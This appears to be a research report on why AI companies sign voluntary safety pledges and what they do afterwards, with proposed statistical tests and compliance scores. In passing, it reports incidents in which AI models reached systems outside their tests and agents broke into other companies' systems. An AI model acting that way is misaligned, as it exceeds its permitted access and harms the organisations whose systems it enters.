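Microsoft's signature on the Paris list also counts against countersignalling. A company that refused to sign because its standing was already secure would be more likely to avoid the Paris list, which included several much smaller companies, than a list of six well-known ones, but Microsoft signed the Paris list and not the other. Amazon signed neither list, so it may have been countersignalling, but it had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the European code with no apparent concern about who else had signed.

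Weak models may explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, despite the companies' size. The day after the lunch, in a post that The Western Journal reproduces, Zuckerberg praised "the leaders of every major American lab" for committing to the controls. Taken literally, this means that Microsoft and Amazon don't have major labs. Their own models may not have been good enough to make them leading developers in this report's sense, though they sold access to models that were good enough. If so, the pledge was written mainly for other companies, and their absence is weak evidence of how leading developers behave.

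### Meta as drafter, Nvidia as signatory

In his post, Zuckerberg comes close to saying outright that Meta is on a par with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, based on the signatures. A first signatory often doesn't know who else will sign, but Zuckerberg had circulated the draft himself. If Meta's models were behind those of the other three, he had as good an opportunity as any later signatory to raise Meta's standing by association with them.

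A company with that aim would probably write about frontier models, ask for little enough that the leading developers would agree, and keep the list of signatories short. The accord fits the first two expectations, but Meta does not seem to have wanted a short list, even though a longer one would have done less for its standing. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and Huang's approach to Nadella suggests that Zuckerberg meant it.

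There is much more evidence that Meta wanted to avoid stricter rules. In May 2026 Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. OpenAI had supported the order. In a mid-August phone call with Trump, Zuckerberg opposed an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, which regulates brokers, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a Politico report. Sacks had proposed a looser, voluntary arrangement modelled on the film industry's trade association.

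Six weeks after that call, Zuckerberg was circulating a voluntary accord that involved no regulator. Eastland describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules at a time of growing public concern. More than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who favoured stricter limits on AI, and elections were due in November. Meta had good reason to offer politicians something milder than a law, whether or not its models were among the best.

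Meta also had customers to reassure. The day before the lunch, it launched Meta Enterprise Platform, which sells AI agents and coding tools to businesses and which Zuckerberg called the company's next major pillar. Businesses that let an agent into their systems will care whether anyone checks it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Meta was one of three signatories that had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. The timing of the launch proves little, though, because the White House lunch was probably scheduled for unrelated reasons.

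Nvidia looks like a better case for the claim of parity until it is compared with other chipmakers. It mainly makes chips, and although it also publishes models, few people would rank it with Anthropic as a developer. Zuckerberg raised its standing by calling it a major American lab. AMD and Broadcom would have gained at least as much from that description. Their chief executives were at the same lunch but didn't sign, and nobody has reported whether they were free to.

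A simpler explanation is that Huang had helped write the text and recruit the other signatories, so it would have been strange for him not to sign. Nvidia also stood to lose a lot from tighter control of AI. According to Asianet Newsable, the company expected to sell roughly twice as many chips in the following year, and Huang had rejected calls for a pause in AI development. The controls would also cost Nvidia less than OpenAI, since Nvidia had fewer powerful models to monitor. A wish to protect its chip market explains Nvidia's signature better than a wish to be seen as a model developer.

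### The European code

Signing the EU code brings practical benefits that the American accord lacks. Under its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion.

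Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went well beyond what the AI Act required. Google made similar complaints, including about delays and the exposure of trade secrets, but signed. Objecting to the code was therefore not enough to keep a company from signing. Meta either objected more strongly than Google or expected to gain less from signing.

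Meta had some reason to find the code more burdensome than its competitors did. Signatories of the copyright chapter promise to respect website owners' instructions to crawlers, avoid known piracy sites and handle complaints from rights holders. At the time, authors were suing Meta over books it had used to train its models. Meta also released model weights for anyone to download, which makes it harder to control what later users do. Kaplan didn't cite either the lawsuits or the open weights as his reason for not signing.

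xAI also objected to the copyright provisions, which it called overreach, and dealt with the problem by signing only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires the most work from a company with a frontier model, which has to write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on its models and disclose serious incidents. A company that simply wanted the cheapest option would hardly have picked it. The chapter is also the only one reserved for the most advanced models, so a company that wanted to look like a leading developer would have picked exactly this one. But xAI's stated objection explains the choice equally well, and it must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright by other means.

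In September 2026, Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI was still listed for only one chapter. The three companies added since the first list were all much smaller. The table compares the code with the two latest frameworks.

| Company | EU code, September 2026 | White House accord | Paris Call, first signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
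| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

Meta's choices support the view that companies sign when a commitment demands little of them, but Microsoft's and Amazon's are harder to explain that way. Meta rejected the European code, which runs to dozens of pages and is backed by a regulator, and signed the American accord, 300 words that its own chief executive had drafted. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. Signing the code may have saved Microsoft work overall, since it makes compliance easier for companies that are subject to the AI Act anyway, and the accord offered no such saving. But counting saved work in this way lets the explanation fit almost any decision.

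Meta's two choices differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of how burdensome each agreement was. In 2025 it was resisting European regulation with the Trump administration's support. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* described the administration as fighting battles for Zuckerberg around the world. Signing the code would have weakened that campaign, whereas the accord pleased the same administration. The decisions were also fourteen months apart, and in that time AI agents broke into other companies' systems and voters became more worried.

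A European pledge with few obligations, or an American one with many, would better test whether Meta cares about who is asking or how much they ask for. The Paris Call comes closest, since it is European and isn't backed by law, and Meta wasn't among its first signatories. That is weak evidence that Meta cared about both. The Paris signatories still accepted independent testing and agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong, and Google stayed away as well.

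## How to test whether a company signed to appear level

Several explanations fit Meta's choices equally well, and most later signatories provide even less evidence of their motives, only a signature on one list and perhaps a press release. A signature alone can't show whether a company was sincere, nervous or hoping to be seen as OpenAI's equal, because all three would sign the same text in the same way.

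A company signed to appear level if it would not have signed, or would have signed later, had no leading developer done so. Nobody can observe this directly, and most companies probably have more than one motive, because the lawyers, the safety team and the press office can each support signing for different reasons. A test can show at most that a wish to appear level made signing more likely across a group of companies.

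### The rival motives

A company could sign late for at least five other reasons. It may intend to make its models safer. It may only want customers, recruits or the public to think it is careful. It may hope to prevent regulation. It may copy other companies because it doesn't know what people will expect of AI developers and copying seems safest. It may want access to officials and to the information that signatories share.

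| Motive | Who signs late | When | What they say | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of parity | Companies behind the leaders whose models outsiders can't easily judge | After leading developers sign, and before a launch or funding round | Name leading developers and describe their own models as comparable | Cite the signature when selling or raising money; may or may not keep the promises |
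| Real safety intent | Companies with risky models or a serious safety team | When they can do the work, whoever else has signed | Describe tests, staff and deadlines | Change their conduct, even where outsiders can't see it |
| Wish to look careful | Companies with cautious customers, hiring needs or a recent scandal | After criticism or an incident | Talk about trust and responsibility | Make the visible changes first |
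| Heading off regulation | Companies that a proposed law would cover | While a law or order is pending | Argue that voluntary measures work | Do less once the threat has passed |
| Imitation under uncertainty | Companies that resemble earlier signatories | Soon after similar companies sign | Repeat standard wording | Copy what similar companies do |
| Access to officials and information | Companies that need contracts, licences or goodwill | When officials ask, often before a summit | Thank officials and mention cooperation | Attend meetings and join testing programmes |

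Evidence is useful only where the possible motives for signing predict different things. For example, a company that signs to imitate others should follow companies like itself, while one that signs to appear level should follow companies ahead of it. Nvidia's signature in September 2023 fits half the motives in the table, because the company named leading developers but also had a large business that governments could help or hinder.

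A non-exhaustive search found no study that applied any of the six tests below to AI companies' signatures, though researchers have applied some of them to other corporate promises.

### Coding what companies say

Researchers could collect everything a company said about signing in the six months afterward, including interviews, filings to investors and letters to politicians. For comparison, they would need the same material from the first signatories and the company's announcements on other safety matters. Two coders, ideally unaware of the hypothesis, would read each statement separately and record whether it names a leading developer, describes the company's models as comparable to those of leading developers, or mentions safety work, customers, officials or regulation.

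Wang and colleagues used two coders in this way to score what the White House signatories had done. The two made 480 judgements each and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Raw agreement makes coders look more reliable than they are, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The companies received about 53% of the available points. If both coders had awarded points at that rate, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, which is fair but not high.

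Correcting for chance agreement matters more when the thing being coded is rare, and comparisons with OpenAI probably are. Suppose each coder finds such a comparison in 10% of statements. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

The idea that later signatories sign to appear level with leading developers would gain support if they compared themselves with those developers more often when announcing their signature than in their other safety announcements. It is important to compare each company's announcements with its own because some companies, such as Cohere, describe themselves as OpenAI's rivals anyway.

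A company's statement may not show whether it signed to appear level. A press officer may name OpenAI only to explain what the pledge is, and a company that wants to appear level needn't say so when it is already listed beside OpenAI as a signatory. Companies' statements may also be so alike that coding them won't distinguish the companies. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, analysed the AI principles that 86 listed companies had published and found mostly the same themes: privacy, transparency, fairness and bias.

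### Measuring the gap on the signing date

If companies sign to appear level, the gap between their best model and the industry's best should help predict when they sign. Researchers would have to use the scores available on the signing date, because a company may have caught up or fallen back afterwards. They could measure the gap in months, so that a company whose best model matches the industry's best from nine months earlier is nine months behind. Because benchmarks change, this would make gaps in 2023 and 2026 easier to compare.

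A hazard model then estimates the chance that a company which hasn't signed yet will sign in a given month:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁G + β₂G² + β₃X)

The baseline chance is h₀, G is the gap in months, and X stands for everything else that might matter, such as a pending law, an approaching summit or a planned release. The squared term lets the chance of signing rise with the gap and then fall. Companies level with the leaders gain little from the comparison, and companies years behind risk looking ridiculous, so if companies sign to appear level, those in between should be the quickest to sign. With invented values of 0.10 for β₁ and −0.004 for β₂, a company twelve months behind is 1.9 times as likely to sign in a given month as one that is level, and a company three years behind is a fifth as likely as the level one.

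In the closest published work, Ahmed and Jia searched for AI principles at 8,734 companies involved in AI and found them at 125. They used a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to see what kind of company publishes principles. The odds of publishing them rose by 22% with each step up a logarithmic scale of job adverts for AI scientists with doctorates. A company's AI patents did not predict whether it published them. Ahmed and Jia conclude that AI researchers, who are scarce, care about responsible AI and can make employers care too, so some companies that want to look careful may be trying to impress recruits more than customers.

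A company that publishes its own principles doesn't appear on a list with other companies, so these results aren't evidence about whether companies sign to appear level. But Ahmed and Jia also ran a check that could be adapted here. They repeated the analysis with demand for AI scientists outside deep learning, who were less scarce, and the relationship disappeared. A similar check would use a pledge that no leading developer has signed. If companies in the middle join it as quickly as they join pledges the leaders have signed, a wish to appear level with OpenAI doesn't explain why they sign.

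The main obstacle is that governments don't publish which companies they invited. Counting an uninvited company as having declined attributes the government's choice to the company. The European code avoids this problem because any provider can sign it, but only three companies have joined it late. Some later signatories of the White House commitments, such as Scale AI, also had no general-purpose model to compare.

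### Comparing conduct before and after

A company that already tested its models carefully will look good after signing even if it has changed nothing. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the change in signatories' conduct with the change at similar companies that didn't sign, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

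Suppose signatories' average score for safety practice rises from 40 to 55 while similar companies' average rises from 38 to 48. The signatories improved by 15 points, but 10 of those probably reflect changes across the industry, which leaves 5 to attribute to signing. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have improved equally had nobody signed. That assumption fails if, for example, a company signs because it has just hired a safety team, since it would have improved anyway.

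Nobody seems to have the right data. Wang and colleagues scored companies only after they had signed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third round of an index that scores companies on how much they disclose. The first round came out in October 2023, just too late to provide a baseline for the second group that joined the White House commitments, but it could provide one for the Seoul commitments. Only six companies appear in all three rounds, though, and five of them signed at Seoul on the first day. That would leave AI21 Labs as the entire comparison group and no later signatories to study.

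Wan and colleagues also changed many of their indicators in 2025. Difference-in-differences corrects for a test that has become harder for everyone, but not for one that has become harder mainly for some companies, such as those that sell to consumers.

Comparisons at a single date are easier to find but prove less. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark of models for public administration, gave the documentation of 39 models scores out of 42. Models from signatories of the European code averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. The paper concludes that signing doesn't make companies more open about training data or computing costs. That may be true, but showing what effect signing had would require scores from before the code existed.

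To test whether a company signed to appear level with its competitors, researchers would need to track its safety work and its claims about its models. The result that would best support this explanation is that signatories start making bolder claims about their standing than similar companies do, while their safety work develops no differently. But a company may have built a better model around the time it signed, and it would make bolder claims for that reason alone.

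### Why breaking the promises doesn't prove the motive

Doing nothing after signing doesn't prove that a company signed for show, so these tests are still needed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories hadn't published the safety framework they promised. The eight include MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed late, but also Zhipu, which signed on the first day.

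Poor compliance is only weak evidence that a company signed to claim parity, because most of the rival motives predict it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is initially a 20% chance that a company signed to claim parity, a 20% chance that it sincerely meant to improve safety, and a 15% chance for each of the other four motives. Suppose a sincere company has a 30% chance of complying poorly, and a company with any other motive has a 60% chance. Learning that the company complied poorly would then raise the chance of parity from 20% to only 22%, and lower the chance of sincerity from 20% to 11%.

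Sincere companies can also look bad. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its model weights. A start-up may have meant its promise but then run out of money or staff. A company that signed to appear level may comply rather well, because a public failure would spoil that impression.

### Share prices

If investors take a signature as evidence of capability, a later signatory's share price should rise when they hear about it. An event study measures how much of the rise is unusual:

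abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from how the share moved with the market in earlier months. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 0.5% on the day of signing, the expected return is 0.6%. If the share actually rises 1.4%, the difference of 0.8% is the abnormal return. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or spread slowly.

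*Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky, Jory and Ngo, 2023) measures how share prices responded to a pledge of August 2019, in which 181 American chief executives promised to serve workers, customers and suppliers as well as shareholders. The 163 listed companies among them gained between 0.24% and 0.40% on average, depending on the days counted. Since the signatories were far larger and more profitable than most companies, Glambosky and colleagues first modelled what kind of company signs, then compared the signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed. They also cite evidence that the pledge surprised investors. If investors had expected it, prices would have moved earlier and the study would have missed the effect.

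Too few listed companies have signed AI pledges to measure how signing affects share prices. Of the eight companies that signed in September 2023, only Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce had publicly traded shares. If each share typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the average of the five moves by about 0.9%, and more if they tend to rise and fall together. An effect of 0.4% would be too small to detect against that movement, and distinguishing it from zero would take roughly a hundred separate signings.

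Other studies suggest that such effects are small or hard to predict. Bhatti, of the University of Warwick, examined 138 announcements of AI investment by 53 large British companies and found an average gain of 0.114% on the day, too little to distinguish from chance. *Does carbon neutrality commitment enhance firm value?* (2023) found that companies lost between 1.21% and 2.09% after promising to become carbon neutral.

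If signing is a claim of parity, a large enough sample of companies should show that followers gain more from it than leading developers do, and that the gain is largest where investors knew least about a company's models. Under the dilution model, followers that have already signed should also lose a little whenever another follower signs. Even if these patterns appear, investors might be responding to something else. When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, officials were considering regulation and Congress was debating bills (The Washington Times, 2023). A rise in share prices that day could have reflected relief at the prospect of lighter rules, in which case companies that hadn't signed but faced the same rules should have gained too.

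Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI were private, so they had no daily share price. Investors value such companies at funding rounds, which are often many months apart, and much else changes in between. Event studies are therefore least useful for young companies trying to raise money, where the hypothesis is most plausible.

### A survey experiment

A real signature may make a company look both capable and careful, and an experiment can measure these effects separately. Investors, or people who buy software for companies, would be split at random into three equal groups and read a profile of the same invented AI developer. The first group's profile would not mention a pledge. The second group's would say that the developer had signed a safety pledge with companies of its own size, and the third group's that it had signed the same pledge with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They would then rate,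 from 0 to 100, how powerful the developer's models are and how carefully it tests them.

The table shows three patterns that might emerge. All the numbers are invented.

| Profile | Parity: capability | Parity: care | Care only: capability | Care only: care | Halo: capability | Halo: care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pledge with companies of its own size | 51 | 58 | 51 | 58 | 57 | 58 |
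| Same pledge with leading developers | 60 | 59 | 52 | 59 | 58 | 59 |

In the parity pattern, signing a pledge raises the developer's rating for care by 8 points and for capability by only 1. Adding famous names raises capability by 9 points and care by 1, as should happen if people infer a developer's capability from who else signed. In the care-only pattern, the famous names add almost nothing to either rating.

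The middle profile is needed to tell the halo pattern from the parity pattern. In the halo pattern, any pledge makes the developer look better at everything. Researchers who compared only the top and bottom rows would see capability rise by 8 points in the halo pattern and 10 in the parity pattern, and could easily mistake one for the other.

The experiment needs many participants. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, and 400 people read each profile, the 9-point effect has a margin of error of about 3 points. With 50 people per profile, the margin is about 8 points, almost as large as the effect itself.

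*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 270 American Reddit users saw an AI assistant with either one function or three. The users noticed that the three-function version could do more, but neither this difference nor the experiment's other variation reliably affected any of the other five judgements measured. A signature would have to work in the other direction, by making a company that seems careful also seem capable, and people may be just as reluctant to draw that inference.

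How the questions are worded and scored also matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in AI companies by averaging three answers, including whether developers put safety before profits and whether they can control their AI. An average like that would hide the difference the experiment is meant to detect. *From tools to thieves* (2025) used separate statements about whether AI is accurate, benefits most people and is safe to use. It combined the answers into one index, but its statements would be a better starting point if researchers kept the answers separate.

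Researchers could also show half the participants the developer's benchmark scores. If the famous names still made the developer look more capable to this group, the objection that anyone can check the scores would be weaker than it seems.

A negative result might be more informative than a clear parity pattern, which wouldn't establish why the companies signed. If investors and buyers don't infer capability from a signature, companies that sign to appear level are wasting their time, and most would presumably notice eventually. The experiment would also probably overstate the effect, because participants are likely to pay more attention to a signature in a six-line profile than in ordinary life.

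### Watching what happens when checking tightens

If companies sign to appear level, fewer followers should join after someone starts checking, as in the dilution model, while leading developers should carry on much as before. Researchers would need to know when each company joined and when checking changed, and they would need a similar framework where checking stayed the same for comparison.

A fall in signatures wouldn't be enough to show that companies had signed to appear level, because most checks also deter companies with other motives. A safety audit will deter any company that doesn't plan to do the safety work, whether it wanted to look capable, please officials or avoid a law. A better check would reveal only capability. A government could require each signatory to state publicly whether it has a model to which the commitments apply, and how that model scores on capability tests.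 This would put little burden on companies that were sincere or only wanted access, so it would mainly deter those that wanted to look more capable than they were.

No government is known to have done this, and the changes that have happened are hard to use as evidence. The 2026 White House accord acquired deadlines in December, but no company had joined after the initial signing, so the rate of joining could not fall. Eight small companies disappeared from the European list shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. This fits the prediction, but nobody has said why they left, and the fines apply to providers whether or not they sign.

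Researchers would also have to be patient. If companies joined a list independently at the rate of the 2023 White House list, nine in a year, about one four-month period in twenty would pass without a new signatory.

### How much sixteen companies can show

The White House list is the longest record of late signing, with seven first signatories and nine later ones. Coders might find comparisons with leading developers in statements from three of the nine and none of the seven. If making such a comparison were unrelated to when a company signed, all three companies would be later signatories about 15% of the time. If coders found comparisons from five of the nine and still none of the seven, that probability would fall to about 3%.

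Averages are shaky as well. Wang and colleagues gave the first seven companies a mean score of 69.0% for keeping their commitments and the next eight 44.6%. The difference is 24 points, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 39. Leaving out Inflection, which scored far below the other six, would widen the difference to about 30. (The sixteen are everyone who signed, not a random sample, so the interval is only a rough guide to how much weight the difference can bear.)

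The small sample would be an even bigger problem for a hazard model. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each factor in the model, so nine late signatures are slightly too few for even one factor, and separating six motives would take at least sixty. Researchers could test many factors one at a time, but with twenty independent comparisons there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level by luck, so they should decide what to measure before they look at the data.

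The companies didn't act independently, either. Eight of the nine signed in the same round, so for any question about timing they are closer to one event than to eight. Adding the other frameworks brings the total to sixteen late signatures, but on only five or six dates. Researchers would learn more from a list that stayed open for years, with a record of who had been invited and who had refused, than from another eight names announced together.

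## What AI companies did after signing

After signing a safety framework, some companies change nothing (symbolic participation), while others change their conduct (substantive participation). Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The Seoul signatories are easier to check on one point because each promised to publish a safety policy, so outsiders can see whether it did and judge the policy's quality.

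### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three: whether a company keeps them in a secure environment, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

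Two of the researchers made the resulting 480 judgements separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them. They ignored leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

| Signed | Companies and scores (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 | 69.0 |
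| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Palantir 46.7, Cohere 43.3, Scale AI 40.0, Adobe 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 | 13.3 |

The mean score for all sixteen companies was 53.3%. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points and Apple earned four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off and the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

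All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, and all five had signed in July 2023. Nvidia published some safety results but did not earn the point because none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. If later signatories mainly wanted to look capable, we would expect them to report capabilities and neglect safety evaluations, but we would expect the same of any company that sells a product and has no model dangerous enough to need such evaluations.

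The paper gives conflicting figures for two of these scores. Its text gives both Palantir and Scale AI 36.7%, while its chart of individual judgements gives them 46.7% and 40.0%. The published averages must come from the chart, because the text's lower scores would reduce the September group's mean to 42.9%. Adobe's score is 36.7% in both places, and the appendix confirms it with a list of eleven points.

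Palantir's two scores differ because the appendix gives it all three points for protecting model weights, on the grounds that it isn't a frontier model developer, while the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero on this. That is also why the paper gives two averages for weight security, 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks and about 17% if it gets none. The lower figure is the better guide to conduct, since Palantir's points don't reflect any evidence of security. Scale AI's scores differ by one point because the chart gives it credit for sharing safety information with other companies and the appendix doesn't.

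### Whether early signatories did better

If each of the seven July signatories is compared with each of the eight from September, the July company wins 49 of the 56 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. (With Scale AI's lower score the figure is 49.5.)

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each scored higher than all eight companies in the September group, so they won all 48 of their comparisons. Inflection scored lower than six of the eight and tied with Adobe and Stability AI.

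The same six companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that admits only developers of frontier models. They averaged 74.4%, and the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. The effect of signing early is hard to separate from that of Forum membership, because every member signed early and Inflection was the only non-member that did. Inflection scored about 8 points below the September group's mean, which is slight evidence against early signing as the cause of the higher scores.

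Forum membership may be a proxy for something else, such as having a powerful model and people who know how to test it. A company's overall size or wealth doesn't explain the scores well, because Apple, IBM and Nvidia were far larger than Anthropic and scored much lower. The money and staff each company devoted to AI safety might explain them, but nobody has published comparable figures.

The scoring also favoured Forum members a little. Wang and colleagues gave credit on one indicator largely for membership, and counted membership as evidence for another. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and the rest shrinks from about 34 points to 30, so most of the gap must have other causes.

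The next table breaks down the scores by commitment, using the chart's individual judgements.

| Commitment | Indicators | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 3 | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 75% | 38% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 38% | 13% (0% without Palantir's free points) |
| Letting outsiders report weaknesses | 2 | 71% | 6% |
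| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 71% | 41% |
| Helping with large problems | 3 | 43% | 33% |

The gap is widest on letting outsiders report weaknesses, where Adobe earned the September group's only point by including its image generator in an existing reward programme. It is much narrower on public reporting and helping with large problems, which a company can do without a frontier model or a team of safety researchers. This pattern is roughly what symbolic participation would produce, but it would also appear if several companies sincerely accepted promises that had little to do with their business.

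### Missing evidence and free points

A zero in this study means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, though only one of the eight commitments required companies to report to the public. Some companies with zeros had done relevant work. Salesforce reported nineteen internal exercises in which staff tried to make its AI misbehave, but got no point for internal testing because it didn't show that the exercises covered the required risks. Scale AI had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, but companies earned credit only for testing their own systems.

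Companies whose models don't produce audio or images got automatic full credit for the commitment to mark AI-generated content. This helped make its average score, 92.2%, the highest for any commitment. Most of the September group received the automatic credit. Without this commitment, the July group averages 64.3% and the September group 36.5%, so the automatic credit had made the gap between them look about 3 points narrower.

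The study was also inconsistent about when a promise didn't apply. Scale AI and Palantir were each scored on a system they sold to customers instead of a model, yet Scale AI got zero for protecting model weights. If Scale AI had been given the points Palantir got for promises that didn't apply, it would have scored 50% and tied with Nvidia.

Wang and colleagues also list eight companies that had published material on the commitments or discussed how they were meeting them. They were the seven July signatories and Salesforce. A company that signed to appear level with OpenAI would have reason to keep reminding people that it had signed, and most later signatories don't seem to have done so. But the list may be incomplete, and even a company that signed for that reason would keep quiet if it had little progress to report. The companies' reports were sometimes generous to themselves. Meta, for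 example, claimed that publishing material about its models met the promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted it only as public reporting.

The only other broad check they found covered just the seven companies that signed in July. A year after that first announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked those companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information, which broadly matches the later scores.

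### Who published a safety policy after Seoul

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the policies that companies have published in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version listed eleven companies and named Nvidia among those yet to publish. Nvidia published its policy on 17 February 2025, bringing the total to twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed twelve in December 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these policies and again found twelve companies in September 2026.

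Ten of the first sixteen signatories (63%) have published a policy, as have two of the four later ones (50%), Magic and Nvidia. If MiniMax had also published one, the later group's share would have been 75%, higher than the first group's.

A company's country predicts whether it has published a safety policy better than its signing date does. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one, though Zhipu signed on the first day and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Seven of the nine American companies that signed on the first day have published one, as have both that joined later. Chinese companies may see less need for their own policies. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that China's rules on labelling and incident reporting make Chinese companies more accountable in some respects than Western ones.

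The other five first signatories without a policy are IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a policy for severe risks. If both counted, twelve of the sixteen first signatories would have kept the promise. Mistral AI has signed the European code, so it may have sent the AI Office an unpublished policy.

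No company outside the twenty signatories appears to have published a comparable policy. Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published one. Signing may lead companies to publish, or companies willing to publish may also be willing to sign.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their first safety policies before the Seoul summit, Google by only four days. Magic published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it was listed as a signatory. Signing therefore required little more of these four companies when it came to publishing a policy. A commitment can leave a company's behavior unchanged because the company has already done what it requires.

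Thirteen of the first signatories had no policy when they signed, and seven of them have published one since. Naver, a South Korean internet company, did so within a month. The other six (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) all published between 3 and 11 February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Their timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and neither the European duties nor California's law on frontier AI applied yet. This is the best evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what companies did. But the companies may only have written down what they were already doing, and xAI's document was a draft.

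Nvidia is the only later signatory that published its first policy after signing. It published the policy ten days later, so it had probably begun writing it before it signed.

### How good the policies are

METR lists nine elements that safety policies share, including capability thresholds (the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards), protection of model weights, and conditions for halting development or deployment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, set a much higher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

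| Company | Seoul signatory | First policy | Elements found by METR (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | September 2023 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | First | December 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | First | February 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | First | February 2025 | 9 | 21% |
| Google | First | May 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | First | February 2025 | 9 | 18% |
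| Amazon | First | February 2025 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | First | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | Later | February 2025 | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | Later | July 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | First | June 2024 | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | First | February 2025 | 4 | 8% |

The two later signatories averaged 13.5%, compared with 20.2% for the first ten. But both scored higher than Naver and Cohere, and Nvidia tied with xAI, so the date of signing is a poor predictor of the quality of any one policy. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, but SaferAI had helped write its policy.

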